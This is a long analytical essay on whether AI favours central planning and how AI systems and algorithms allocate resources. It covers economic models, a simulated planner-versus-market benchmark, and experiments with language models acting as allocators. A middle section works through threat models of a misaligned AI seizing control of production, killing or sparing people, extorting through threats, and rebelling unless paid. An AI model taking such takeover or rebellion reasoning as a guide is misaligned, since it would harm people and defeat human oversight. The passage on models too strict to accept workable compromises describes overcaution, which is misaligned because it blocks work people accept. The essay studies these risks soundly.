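Let v be the yield of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager receives

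- λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns a café.

The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing income. Each party gets the average of what it adds to the business across the six possible orders in which the three could join. In one of these orders, a manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In three, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone, which brings in income only if the manager owns a café.

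Headquarters owning the cafés therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So whenever this condition holds, central ownership produces more in total.

Suppose a manager alone could get a fifth of the yield, so α = 0.2. Central ownership is then sure to be better if λ is above 1.6. If running the cafés together doubles the yield, a manager receives 0.33v under central ownership and 0.27v under local ownership. If it raises the yield by only 30 per cent, the figures are 0.22v and 0.27v. Central ownership could still be better in that case if headquarters' own investments mattered enough, because a λ above 1.6 is sufficient but not necessary.

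### When knowledge can't be moved

All of this assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then consider Hayek's case, where the café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, the second adds nothing when headquarters works with only the first café's manager, because only the other manager knows how to run it.

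The multiplier λ then no longer affects the manager's incentive. The manager receives v/6, or 0.17v, under central ownership and still receives v/6 + αv/2, or 0.27v in the example, under local ownership. Headquarters' incentive is the same under both. So as long as managers could earn anything on their own, local ownership is better however large λ is.

AI removes the barrier by turning local knowledge into something headquarters can copy. It can read old records, learn an expert's habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. The change began before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

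AI also lets headquarters attend to more places at once. For N managers who are all alike, of whom headquarters can coordinate only K, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters needs a λ above about 6 if it can coordinate 20 of them, but only above about 1.2 if it can coordinate all 100.

But a café chain is much easier to run than an economy. Its headquarters buys coffee and ovens at market prices, and if it chooses badly, customers go to its rivals. A planner for the whole economy would have neither market prices nor rivals. The model also assumes that managers are people who need incentives to work hard, so it is less useful for understanding a business with no people in it.

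### Forces in the other direction

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, an economist's reply to the model, Goldfarb also doubts that the model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Goldfarb accepts that AI could concentrate control within organisations but thinks it could just as well disperse control. For example, a café brand's headquarters also has unspoken knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while much of the cafés' work is already written down in a manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to copy, the managers could leave and compete with the brand. One person with a capable AI could do the work of whole departments. Such tools may also spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months.

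Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for the first of these possibilities, but think central control will still be better where activities depend heavily on one another. They also discuss limits on centralisation. AI may continue to do badly in rare situations on which there is little data. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Even an economy run entirely by AI would face unforeseen events that no contract covered, which is a reason to let local systems decide. Laws may require a human decision, and people may simply prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

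The evidence so far gives some support to the view that computers favour large firms, but doesn't settle the matter. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. But the computers behind that change cost far more than an AI subscription does today, which even a small café can afford. Much also depends on who supplies the AI. Even if a thousand cafés remain independently owned, a supplier that rents the same AI to all of them could raise the price for everyone or cut any of them off.

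### A simulated contest

Simulations let economists test a planner and a market on identical economies, which they can't do with real countries. A benchmark that Fernández Salguero published in June 2026 generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner's demand data have an average error of about 3 per cent, and it solves x = Ax + d and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms and prices adjust to each other over ten rounds. An augmented version of the market has steadier prices and larger reserves.

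A scoring program then adds up eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss, where lower is better. The program uses many sets of weights because people disagree about which harms matter most.

| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, ten main economies | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Mean loss, five further economies | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
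| Share of essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy and under every set of weights. It also won in another hundred economies that Fernández Salguero generated as a check. Fernández Salguero gives strong evidence that the contest is unfair, so these wins may not mean that planning is much better.

The simplest problem is that many sectors of the simulated market have no firms. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random, and in a representative economy this left 61 of the 150 sectors empty. No firm can move into an empty sector, however high prices go there. The planner, by contrast, sets a production target for all 150. Running more simulations doesn't help, because each one leaves about two-fifths of the sectors empty.

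The planner has other advantages. It can use the table of recipes, which the market's firms don't have, though they also don't have to buy the inputs it lists. The planner's rules require it to meet at least 94 per cent of the demand for essentials where capacity allows, and the scoring program penalises shortages of essentials. The market has no emergency stocks or rationing to match this. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero in advance, so the planner can't lose points for spying on anyone or refusing an appeal.

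The scoring program even counts total output as if all of it reached households. In the electricity and steel example, households wanted 60 units of electricity, and the economy had to make 100 because industry used the other 40. If a planner made only 60, the benchmark would show no shortage of electricity, although much of it would go to industry instead of households.

Fernández Salguero concludes only that nobody can dismiss planning just because the equations are large. A fairer contest would give the planner and the market the same factories, let firms enter empty sectors, and make the planner find out the recipes instead of receiving them. The planner might still win sometimes, especially in emergencies and with essential goods, where a simple rule about priorities helps a lot, though a market with the same rule might do about as well.

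### Efficient planning and power

Suppose an AI planner overcame all three obstacles and produced what people wanted with less waste than any market. Acemoglu argues in the Project Syndicate column that the concentration of power would remain a major cause for concern, though he calls even the computing and data collection "a very big if". The planner would need to know what every warehouse held and every household used, and whoever directed it could use that knowledge for other purposes.

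Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information to plan with, and he used it to take as much grain as he could. The famine did not happen because he miscalculated how much food the region needed, and better data would have helped his officials find more grain to take.

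## What an AI in control would leave to people

Once Stalin's officials could find the grain, a Ukrainian village's food depended on how much Stalin chose to leave it. An AI that controlled production would have a similar choice about everyone. Even if nobody had built it to share, it might leave people some food, energy and land because they had something to sell, because it cared about them slightly, or because it had so much that taking the rest would do little for its goals. A few people who owned all the machines could leave others something for the same reasons, though some of these reasons apply much better to human owners than to an AI.

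### What people could sell

The usual economic case for optimism is comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at every task. Take a machine and a person who can each do two jobs that an AI wants done:

| In one hour | Circuit boards assembled | or crates of scrap sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 60 | 30 |
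| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is far better at both jobs, but it could assemble 2 boards in the time it takes to sort one crate, while the person gives up only half a board. Both sides gain if the AI gives the person anything between half a board and 2 boards for each crate sorted. At 1 board per crate, the person gets 2 boards for an hour of sorting instead of making 1, and the AI gets two crates sorted for 2 boards instead of giving up 4. The same trades would work if the AI were a thousand times faster at both jobs, because it would still give up 2 boards for each crate it sorted.

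The example leaves out the energy and land the person uses. The average person now uses about 55 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. Suppose that would run the machine for an hour. In an eight-hour day the person sorts 16 crates, which is worth at most 32 boards to the AI, but the machine could have assembled 60 boards with the same energy. The AI therefore loses at least 28 boards a day by leaving the person that energy, even if it gives the person nothing else. The land for the person's house and food adds to the loss. If the machine were a thousand times faster on the same energy, it would assemble 60,000 boards, while the person's day of work would still be worth at most 32.

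This can happen without theft. In a market, AI-run firms would pay up to 60 boards for a day's energy, while the person would earn at most 32. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes an optimist who accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, but expects governments to prevent this by taxing those owners or limiting how much energy AI may use. That may well be right where governments still have the power to do so, but people would then be relying on government for protection, not on trade. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, not whether anyone will earn enough to live on.

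An AI in control might not trade with people at all. Ricardo's principle compares trade with what each side would have if left alone, so it assumes that either side can refuse. An AI that could take people's land would not need to bargain with them for it.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people won't share the fate of horses, whose numbers fell after cars arrived, because people can specialise in work that complements AI and, unlike horses, own the wealth that automation will create. Ownership is the better reason. It could protect ordinary people if many of them hold shares or land and the courts enforce their rights, but it doesn't protect people who have already lost control of production.

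### Rulers who need their subjects

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare may still have a reason not to take everything people produce. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies economists' work on predatory governments to such an AI. If several of these AIs compete and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much will lose its producers to a rival. If a single AI rules everyone, it has what Thompson, following the economist Mancur Olson, calls an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in people, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI may have to pay them in advance because it can't steal goods that don't exist yet.

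Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

Of these conditions, patience protects people only if the AI gains more by keeping them than by replacing them. Suppose people produce 100 units a year as long as they can keep 60. The AI can take 40 every year, or take all 100 once and get nothing afterwards. If it values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the steady 40 is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 in total, so a patient AI would take only 40 a year. But suppose it could also clear the people off the land and install machines that produced 200 units a year, all for itself. That would be worth 2,000, so a patient AI would have a reason to get rid of the people.

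Thompson's reasoning is strongest while people can make things that machines can't make as well using the same land and energy. The same limit applies to human owners, which is the fear behind the intelligence curse.

### The Sun and seventy-seven dollars

Another hope rests on the size of the Solar System. Earth is a tiny part of it, so perhaps a superintelligence would get its resources elsewhere and leave people alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks this is a mistake. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap in them, and the gap would let through a fraction of the Sun's output equal to

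πR²/4πD² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where R is the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, and D is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. That is less than half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares it with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH. The same fraction of $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to a stranger just because he would hardly notice it. Nor could the stranger get $77 by selling Arnault a biscuit, since the shops sell the same biscuit for much less.

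One reply is that Arnault couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone. Giving it to 8.2 billion people would take about $630 billion, almost four times his fortune, whereas the AI would have to spare only one inhabited planet. Another reply is that very rich people do give money away. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that they choose the causes. An AI could also choose among a huge number of uses for half a billionth of the Sun's light, and keeping Earth alive would be only one of them.

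The argument therefore refutes the idea that the AI would spare people merely because it had plenty. It doesn't show that the AI wouldn't want to spare them, and Yudkowsky argues for that on other grounds. If the AI did want to, sparing them would take very few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 820 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

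But people's share would be this small only if the AI could already reach most of the Solar System. While it was confined to Earth, people would take up a much larger share of the resources it could use. Their present energy use is about 1.6 per cent of what machines could release before seriously warming the planet. That is about 35 million times the share of sunlight that the AI would give up by leaving a gap in its collectors. The AI would also have to decide what to do about people on Earth before it had built anything around the Sun.

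In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. For an AI patient enough to consider everything it might eventually reach in space, that delay would probably mean losing well under a billionth of its resources.

### Would a little care be enough?

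If keeping people alive takes so few resources, an AI would only have to care about them a little to do it. Roughly, it would spare them if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of everything else it could achieve. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI might well care that much. In a comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, an essay by Nate Soares, Christiano points out that people care a little about the preferences of others they deal with, even powerless ones. AI systems learn a great deal from human writing and behaviour, so they might pick up some of the same concern.

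Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or expect others, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. But Greenblatt thinks that in about one case in five, such a motive would not be enough. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay to save them. If several AIs were racing to expand, each might fall behind by stopping to protect people. And an AI with a vast number of projects might never get round to such a minor one, as often happens in large organisations. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that the motive exists and is enough.

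Slight concern would do much less to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win. Allowing for that and other dangers, Greenblatt expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AI takes over, and puts the chance that everyone dies at about 25 per cent. Christiano, who also takes slight concern seriously, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill billions. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes was more doubtful that an AI would have any reason to care, and put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. No experiment has tested any of these figures, and the disagreement is mostly about what training leads an AI to care about, which nobody can yet predict well.

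Soares makes a different objection, that "caring about people's preferences" could mean many things. An AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to use such power, and they might ruin themselves. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares suspects that people who met a weaker alien species would also be tempted to improve the aliens instead of giving them what they wanted.

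Christiano replies that ordinary kindness doesn't need a theory of what people would want after ideal reflection. Someone trying to help creatures that can talk will usually try another plan if they say they hate the first one. By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive but change them in ways it preferred.

Christiano's reply seems right about killing, but an AI that spared people could still treat them very badly. It might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Greenblatt notes that scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that set aside very few resources for people would have a reason to choose the option that used the least, as long as it considered that option good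 enough. A stronger desire can also outweigh a small amount of care. Many people would rather chickens didn't suffer, but factory farms slaughter tens of billions of them a year because people also want cheap meat.

Human owners would probably start with more than slight concern, since almost everyone cares about some other people. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the income they could draw from their $16 trillion of wealth without reducing it. If the owners of an economy a thousand times larger than today's gave away 6 per cent of its output, that would be sixty times what the world now produces.

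The figure is less encouraging as evidence of how generous people are, because it suggests that enormous wealth hasn't made them give away most of what they have, even though they could easily afford to. People who had seized control of an economy might also be less generous than the average billionaire, and they could spend the whole 6 per cent on projects such as opera houses rather than on people in need.

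### How much is more worth?

How an AI or an owner would behave depends on both how much it cares about others and how much it gains from having more. An owner with satiable preferences gains less and less from having more, and might want a tenth house much less than a second. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have linear preferences, meaning it would gain as much from the last unit of resources as from the first.

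An AI in control might put a thousandth as much weight on people's resources as on its own. If the value it places on each grows in proportion to the amount, it gives people nothing, however rich it becomes, because it always gains more by keeping the next unit. If the value instead grows with the logarithm of the amount, it gives people about a thousandth of the total. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, that would be about as much as the whole world produces now.

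Logarithmic preferences also make it less attractive to fight over a growing total. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources, and the total is about to grow 1,000-fold. A party that keeps its half gets 1,000 times what it has now, a gain in utility of ln 1000 = 6.9. If it takes everything, it gets 2,000 times what it has now, a gain of ln 2000 = 7.6, which is only 0.7 more.

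Now suppose an attempt to take everything might fail, leaving the party with only what it has today and therefore no gain. If the chance of failure is p, the attempt is worth (1 − p) × 7.6 on average, which is less than 6.9 once p is above about 9 per cent. With linear preferences, p would have to be about 50 per cent. The same calculation for other amounts of growth gives these results:

| Growth in total resources | Gain from keeping half (log) | Gain from taking all (log) | Risk that makes the grab not worth it (log) | The same risk (linear) |
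|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 1.1 | 63% | 75% |
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 3.0 | 23% | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 | 14.5 | 5% | 50% |

If a failed attempt could start a war and destroy what both sides already had, a smaller risk would be enough to deter it.

Drexler admits that the logarithm is only a rough guide. It treats a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, although most people on $100,000 would care much more about the first. Correcting this would probably strengthen the argument, because the second half of a vast fortune would then matter even less. A more serious limitation is that the parties must foresee the growth and make a single decision about all of it. About seventeen steps of 50 per cent compound to nearly 1,000-fold growth. A party that considered only the next step would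 always face the choice in the top row of the table, where taking everything is tempting even at a high risk.

People also want some things that growth can't supply. Drexler accepts that competition for status limits the argument, and that a desire for power over others remains a problem however much there is to share. These motives are a greater worry with human owners than with most imaginable AIs, since an AI that wanted paperclips would have no particular interest in being above anyone. But the AI would be more likely to have linear preferences, valuing each additional unit of resources as much as the last. Some human owners might have them too. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people may want to live twice as long, run twice as many happy copies of themselves, or own galaxies as collector's items.

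Developers might be able to influence an AI's preferences before it gains control. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to gain less and less from further resources, whatever else they turn out to want. They give the example of an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is its wealth in dollars. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning the universe, and that people who promise to pay it have a 51 per cent chance of keeping their word. It will choose to cooperate for a payment of just under $394. An AI with linear preferences would want more than half the universe.

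An offer of payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. An AI that was almost certain to win would rebel, and one that already controlled production would have won. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* has the same limitation. It recommends giving AI systems harmless things they turn out to want, such as a high score for their work, but predicts that this will stop protecting people once AI is vastly more powerful than they are. Drexler's calculation also depends on a risk of failure, so it mostly doesn't apply to an AI that rules without rivals. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by sharing if its preferences could be fully satisfied, but it would still need some reason to share, such as the slight concern for people that Christiano describes.

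### Bargains over galaxies

Where several parties do keep some power, great abundance gives them more to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant human civilisation, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it exists. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get almost everything it wanted. People and an AI could make a similar bargain. Most people would be content with the Earth and its surroundings, and a paperclip maximiser would lose little by giving these up if it got the rest.

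Such bargains work much less well between two parties with linear preferences who want the same matter for different purposes. If one wants to turn every galaxy into paperclips and the other wants staples, neither has much to offer the other. People also can't bargain with an AI unless it has a reason to keep its side of the deal, or at least something to lose if it doesn't. An AI that could take the Earth by force wouldn't need to give people a galaxy in exchange for it.

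Threats can also make bargaining dangerous. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. An AI that cared nothing for people could likewise threaten to harm them, to extort resources from human owners or another AI that did care. Giving in would make the AI more powerful, but refusing might lead it to harm the people it had threatened. Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of an otherwise good bargain, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

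Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that everyone values a little, which could include making sure that nobody goes hungry. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each of them values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that they all value, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting separately, they all fill their galaxies with copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it in exchange for one galaxy of copies, and is a thousand times better off.

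A second example adds basic goods, such as food and shelter, which people want most but soon have enough of. In this example, total wealth is $100 trillion and the population is 10 billion.

| Who decides | Spent on basics | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

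The ruler values the shared good as much as everyone else does but spends nothing on it. The good is worth buying only when about 5 billion people act together, because each values a copy 5 billion times as much as the shared good. If the ratio were a few thousand, a few thousand people would be enough.

The people in the last row have to stop one another from free-riding, because each would prefer to keep making copies while everybody else paid for the shared good. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would fail if one person refused, and a looser contract would tempt people to leave the paying to others. Forethought therefore thinks taxation is the most promising method, though it requires a government strong enough to tax the owners of galaxies.

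Spreading wealth more widely doesn't always help the shared good. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to causes they believe in, whatever the money can achieve, so coordination wouldn't change how much they give. One ruler may spend more on the shared good than many separate owners would if personal wants are easy to satisfy. If there were 1,000 plots of land, a ruler who wanted one palace would leave 999 free, while 600 owners who each wanted a palace would leave 400.

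These arrangements would work much better with human owners than with an AI in sole control. Owners are likely to share some values with one another and with the people who depend on them, and a tax could make them act on those values together. Like the ruler in the table, an AI with no rivals would have nobody to coordinate with, and no government could tax it.

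## How AI systems and algorithms allocate resources today

No AI system runs an economy yet, so nobody can observe how one would share out what it produced. But researchers have put language models in charge of small simulated communities, and governments and hospitals already use software to help decide who gets housing, home care and medical treatment. The experiments give models much more freedom than any agency would, while the deployed systems' mistakes affect real people.

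### A language model as mayor

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had each of 20 language models play the mayor of a small town. The mayor assigns maths problems and research questions one at a time to 12 residents, who earn a commission for each task whether or not they succeed. The residents are smaller language models, some much more capable or cheaper to run than others. The mayor starts with everyone's test scores and gets an updated record of their work after each round. Its instructions are to be both fair and efficient. As mayor, each model went through 63 sequences of 50 tasks.

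This benchmark measures efficiency as return on cost, the reward for correct answers divided by the computing time that all the attempts took. Shi and colleagues measured fairness with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is the average gap across all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by twice the average share. If four people get 3 tasks each, the Gini is 0. If they get 6, 4, 2 and 0, the average gap is 2.5 and twice the average share is 6, so the Gini is about 0.42. If one person gets all 12 tasks, it is 0.75, and in a very large group it would be close to 1.

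The benchmark's fairness score is 1 − Gini. When some people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, this is simply the fraction of people who get something, so a score of 0.5 is as unequal as dividing all the work among half the town. The overall score is

(1 − Gini) × return on cost.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also tested random assignment and some simple rules.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
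|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: the few most efficient residents | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model overall) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model overall) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and a rule that favoured whoever had received the fewest tasks beat all 20. One model, Grok 4, was both less fair and less efficient than that rule.

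Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, meaning willing to accept severe inequality for the sake of greater output. The results don't fit this well, because the models' allocations were very unequal but produced surprisingly little output. No model scored above about 69 on efficiency, while a mayor who cared only about output could have scored about 122 by using the simple efficiency rule.

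It seems more likely that many of the models misjudged who was doing good work. Grok 4 gave out tasks largely according to the residents' initial test scores, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with only 0.26 for their actual return on cost. A model that keeps giving tasks to residents with high test scores after they have done poor work isn't maximising returns. DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall, relied less on the test scores (0.56) and more on results (0.76).

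Shi and colleagues also had nine models give their reasons in one short sentence before choosing, and inequality rose in eight of them. The researchers take this as a sign that models become more utilitarian when they think less, but efficiency rose in only five of the nine. Hunyuan-TurboS got worse on both measures, with its Gini rising from 0.55 to 0.74 and its efficiency falling from 69 to 47.

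Threats and temptations had a clearer effect. Ten of the models received an added prompt saying either that an unfair mayor risked dismissal or that greater fairness would strengthen the mayor's position. Each prompt raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency, by about 6 points for the threat and 7 for the temptation. Claude Sonnet 4 changed most under the threat, and its fairness score rose from 0.48 to 0.70. But both prompts also ordered the mayor to be fair, which may have caused much of the change. Two other prompts that praised fairness without ordering it raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

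The town is a poor stand-in for human welfare, because language models don't need the commission and none of the residents is ill or hungry. Multiplying fairness by efficiency is also only one way to combine them. Even so, the experiment shows that a language model can follow a reasonable-sounding instruction and still allocate resources worse than a very simple rule would.

### What models choose when asked to be fair

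An instruction to be fair can mean several things. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested which of these meanings models follow. One problem has two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
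| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The greatest total |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The most for the worse-off person |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal value |

The last two options throw an item away, as people sometimes do to avoid inequality when asked to divide things fairly.

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten resource-division problems from an earlier experiment with people, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The human participants chose a division that made the values of the shares as equal as possible in 30.7 per cent of their answers, compared with 6.5 to 8.5 per cent for the models. The models were more likely than the participants to choose the division with the greatest total value. They also often chose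 divisions in which nobody preferred anyone else's share.

In one problem, three people could receive items worth 45, 40 and 45 to them, with 5 units of money left over. Giving the money to the second person gives all three the same value and wastes nothing. Human participants did this 55 per cent of the time, GPT-4o did it 8 per cent of the time, Gemini 2 per cent, and the other two models never did.

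When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "an allocation" or the most desirable allocation rather than a fair one, every model defaulted to the greatest total. Asking for fairness therefore changed the models' choices, but didn't bring them close to people's.

Part of the problem was finding an equal division. The models often gave each item to whoever valued it most, which tends to produce a high total but rarely equality. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of ready-made divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem. Claude usually chose it too, but Gemini and Llama almost never did. On one menu where every option was unequal, GPT-4o chose the division with the smallest gap 89 per cent of the time, while Gemini chose the one with the largest gap 93 per cent of the time. The models thus failed to produce equal divisions for different reasons,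 which a researcher could not have seen from those divisions alone.

Irrelevant details could also change the outcome. For every model except GPT-4o, listing the same people or items in a different order changed the most common answer in some problems. A housing office couldn't defend an allocation that depended on the order in which applicants were listed.

### Newer models

These models date from 2024. Current ones are much better at arithmetic, but this hasn't brought their judgements closer to people's. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people who had answered the same questions. Each question is put to one of four imaginary pirates who have divided ten pieces of treasure, and is about that pirate's own share. In one, the pirate gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 from a treasure worth $236, which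 is well above a quarter.

The seven models in the main comparison matched people's individual answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 per cent, less than Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, which matched 67 per cent. The models agreed with people most often when a share was very large or very small, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

Most of the models were stricter than people. In one comparison, every share met one of three modest standards, such as being worth at least a quarter of the whole. When people could see everyone's share, they accepted 86 per cent of these, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent. Han and colleagues point out that strictness has a drawback, since an exactly fair division of things like houses or donated organs often doesn't exist. A model that accepts only an exactly fair division could block a compromise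 that everyone involved would accept.

The models also accepted swaps that would help both pirates more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas people did so less than half the time. Most models never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, though a fair number of people did. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models tended to judge it by a fairness standard, but when asked whether they wanted to trade, they mostly considered their own gain. The models were judging as recipients, so these results don't directly show how they would divide resources among other people.

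Another experiment suggests that models may copy whatever pattern of allocation they see around them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), groups of eight AI agents, split into two teams with arbitrary names, gave out points over ten rounds. Many models favoured their own team. But when the researchers wrote a history in which the team had treated everyone equally, the favouritism disappeared in all 15 OpenAI models they tested. When the history favoured the other team, the agents did too. An AI that learned from a housing office's past decisions might therefore continue both the office's good habits and its prejudices.

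In that experiment, the typical advantage agents gave their own team fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves and giving points away left them with fewer. Results with imaginary points should therefore be interpreted cautiously.

### Ranking real households

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used records of people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. They had two small models compare pairs of households and choose which should get scarce long-term housing, then combined each model's choices into a full ranking. They repeated the process once for each model. If a model assessed housing need consistently, its two rankings should have been nearly the same.

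The models did not rank people consistently from one run to the next. The agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A young person near the top of the list on one run could have been near the bottom on the next. The rankings also had almost no relationship to the official scores the city used.

The official scores are not a perfect standard either. Critics say they are biased and oversimplify people's needs, and among families and young people they hardly predicted who got intensive help. The models were also very small, because the researchers had to keep confidential records on their own computers. Larger models might well be more consistent, since in a separate test with ten published pairs of households, they usually gave the same answer each time a pair was repeated.

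In that test, each household came with a predicted risk of becoming homeless again. When shown only this prediction, seven of the eight models tended to give the better housing to the household at lower risk, although US homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first. A model could apply the wrong principle with perfect consistency, so measuring its reliability alone would not reveal the problem.

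### What a ranking does when supplies run short

Most of the software that public agencies use to allocate resources today is simpler than a language model. It scores people, and the agency serves those with the highest scores first. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show that this design can produce large gaps between groups even if every score is accurate and nobody discriminates between people with the same score.

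Suppose 200 households need homes, 100 in each of two neighbourhoods. The agency puts 90 Northside households in a high-priority band and 10 in a low-priority one, and does the reverse for Southside. Under strict ranking, it houses the whole high band before the low one, and uses a lottery if homes run out partway through a band. Alternatively, it could reserve 60 per cent of the homes for the high band and 40 per cent for the low one.

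| Homes available | Strict ranking: Northside | Strict ranking: Southside | Reserved shares: Northside | Reserved shares: Southside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 95% | 55% | 87% | 63% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 58% | 42% |
| 50 | 45% | 5% | 29% | 21% |

With 150 homes and strict ranking, a household in Northside is 1.7 times as likely to get a home as a household in Southside. With 100 homes, it is nine times as likely. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this ratio can grow without limit as resources become scarcer. With reserved shares, the ratio stays at about 1.4.

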